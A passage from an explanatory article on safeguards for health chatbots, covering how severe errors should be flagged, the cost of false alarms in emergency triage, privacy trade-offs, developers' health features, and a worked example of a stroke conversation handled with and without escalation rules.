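Averages can also hide an unacceptable error. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* flags critical safety failures separately, and a good score elsewhere can't cancel the flag. If monitoring followed the same rule, one confirmed case of a chatbot telling a person with obvious stroke symptoms to rest would lead to an immediate investigation, whatever the monthly error rate.

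The company can withdraw only the chatbot's advice on urgency, replace it with phone numbers, and keep the explanations of lab reports. It can also return to the previous model if it still has access to it, which it may not if another developer runs the model.

### What all of this costs

Each added safeguard can bring more false alarms. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot health questions, 1,000 of them have an emergency, and the chatbot misses 100. Added checks catch 50 of those, and 35 of the 50 follow the advice and reach care. If the checks also wrongly tell 2% of everyone else to go to hospital, and 70% of them go, that causes about 14,000 needless visits, or 400 for each person helped. To reduce that to 40, the checks could raise false alarms for no more than about 0.2% of people without an emergency.

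This is hard but may be achievable, since many ordinary questions mention no symptoms. A company has to test its safeguards on many everyday questions, because a rule that does very well on emergencies could still be unusable in practice.

Every added safeguard also increases the risk to privacy. Follow-up questions draw out details people might not have volunteered, logs preserve them, and clinicians who sample conversations read them. Someone worried about an abortion or a mental illness may say less if they know a stranger could read the chat, which would make the advice worse. Companies can reduce the risk by removing names, deleting old logs and limiting who sees them, but a detailed account of an illness can identify a person even without a name.

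### What developers say they have built

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space for health with privacy protections and a design informed by physicians. When OpenAI opened the feature to US users in July, it let them choose what to connect, including Apple Health and supported medical records, and review and update the details ChatGPT uses.

Giving a chatbot access to a user's medical records could prevent some errors. If the records show that the user takes a blood thinner, the chatbot should treat a bump on the head as more urgent. But sharing records exposes far more personal information than asking a single question. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* presents health and AI experts' views on the benefits and drawbacks. Records also can't show a symptom that began an hour ago, so the chatbot still has to ask about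 new symptoms.

OpenAI has also improved the model that most people use. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports the company's finding that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the free default, performed about as well as its frontier models on its own health evaluations. This matters because people who can't afford a doctor are unlikely to pay for a better chatbot.

Sword Health's system goes further on escalation by making the chatbot follow a protocol once it detects a risk. The company tested the system with two widely used models, which suggests that other developers could put a similar layer around their own models without retraining them.

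### One conversation with a footer and with added safeguards

A 67-year-old woman is having a stroke. She felt dizzy after dinner, and at ten at night she asks a chatbot whether she can sleep it off. Her left hand has also been clumsy since the dizziness began, but she doesn't mention it because she thinks she slept on the hand during her afternoon nap.

In the first version, the chatbot has only a footer warning that AI can make mistakes. It replies much as ChatGPT did to Hua and colleagues, with self-care advice first, then a list of emergency signs, then questions. She reads the first lines, drinks a glass of water and feels slightly better. If she gets as far as the list, she sees "weakness", doesn't connect it with her clumsy hand, and goes to bed. The footer couldn't have helped her much, because the reply contained no mistakes.

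In the second version, her first message triggers no emergency rule, since dizziness alone usually isn't an emergency. But the system can't choose a level of care yet, so it tells her to stay seated and asks her to hold both arms out in front of her, then say whether one drifts down, whether either hand feels clumsy or numb, and whether her speech sounds normal. She replies that her left hand is clumsy but that she slept on it.

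An LLM might accept her explanation and keep discussing dizziness. Here, a fixed rule treats sudden dizziness with a new problem on one side of the body as a possible stroke, whatever the user thinks caused it. The reply now begins by telling her to call 911 because this could be a stroke, and a button below that instruction dials the number. A second sentence explains that only a hospital scan can tell a stroke from a harmless cause, and that she should tell the ambulance crew when the symptoms started because some treatments work only in the first few hours.

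She writes that her husband thinks it's nothing and that she would rather wait until morning. The instruction stays on the screen, and the chatbot gives no advice on sleeping. It asks whether her husband can make the call, and he does. The following week, a clinician reviewing flagged conversations confirms that the rule fired at the right moment.

It could still have gone wrong. She might have closed the app when the chatbot asked her to hold out her arms, or done the test carelessly and reported that everything was normal. A woman of the same age who really had slept on her arm would have got the same instruction and might have faced a large ambulance bill.
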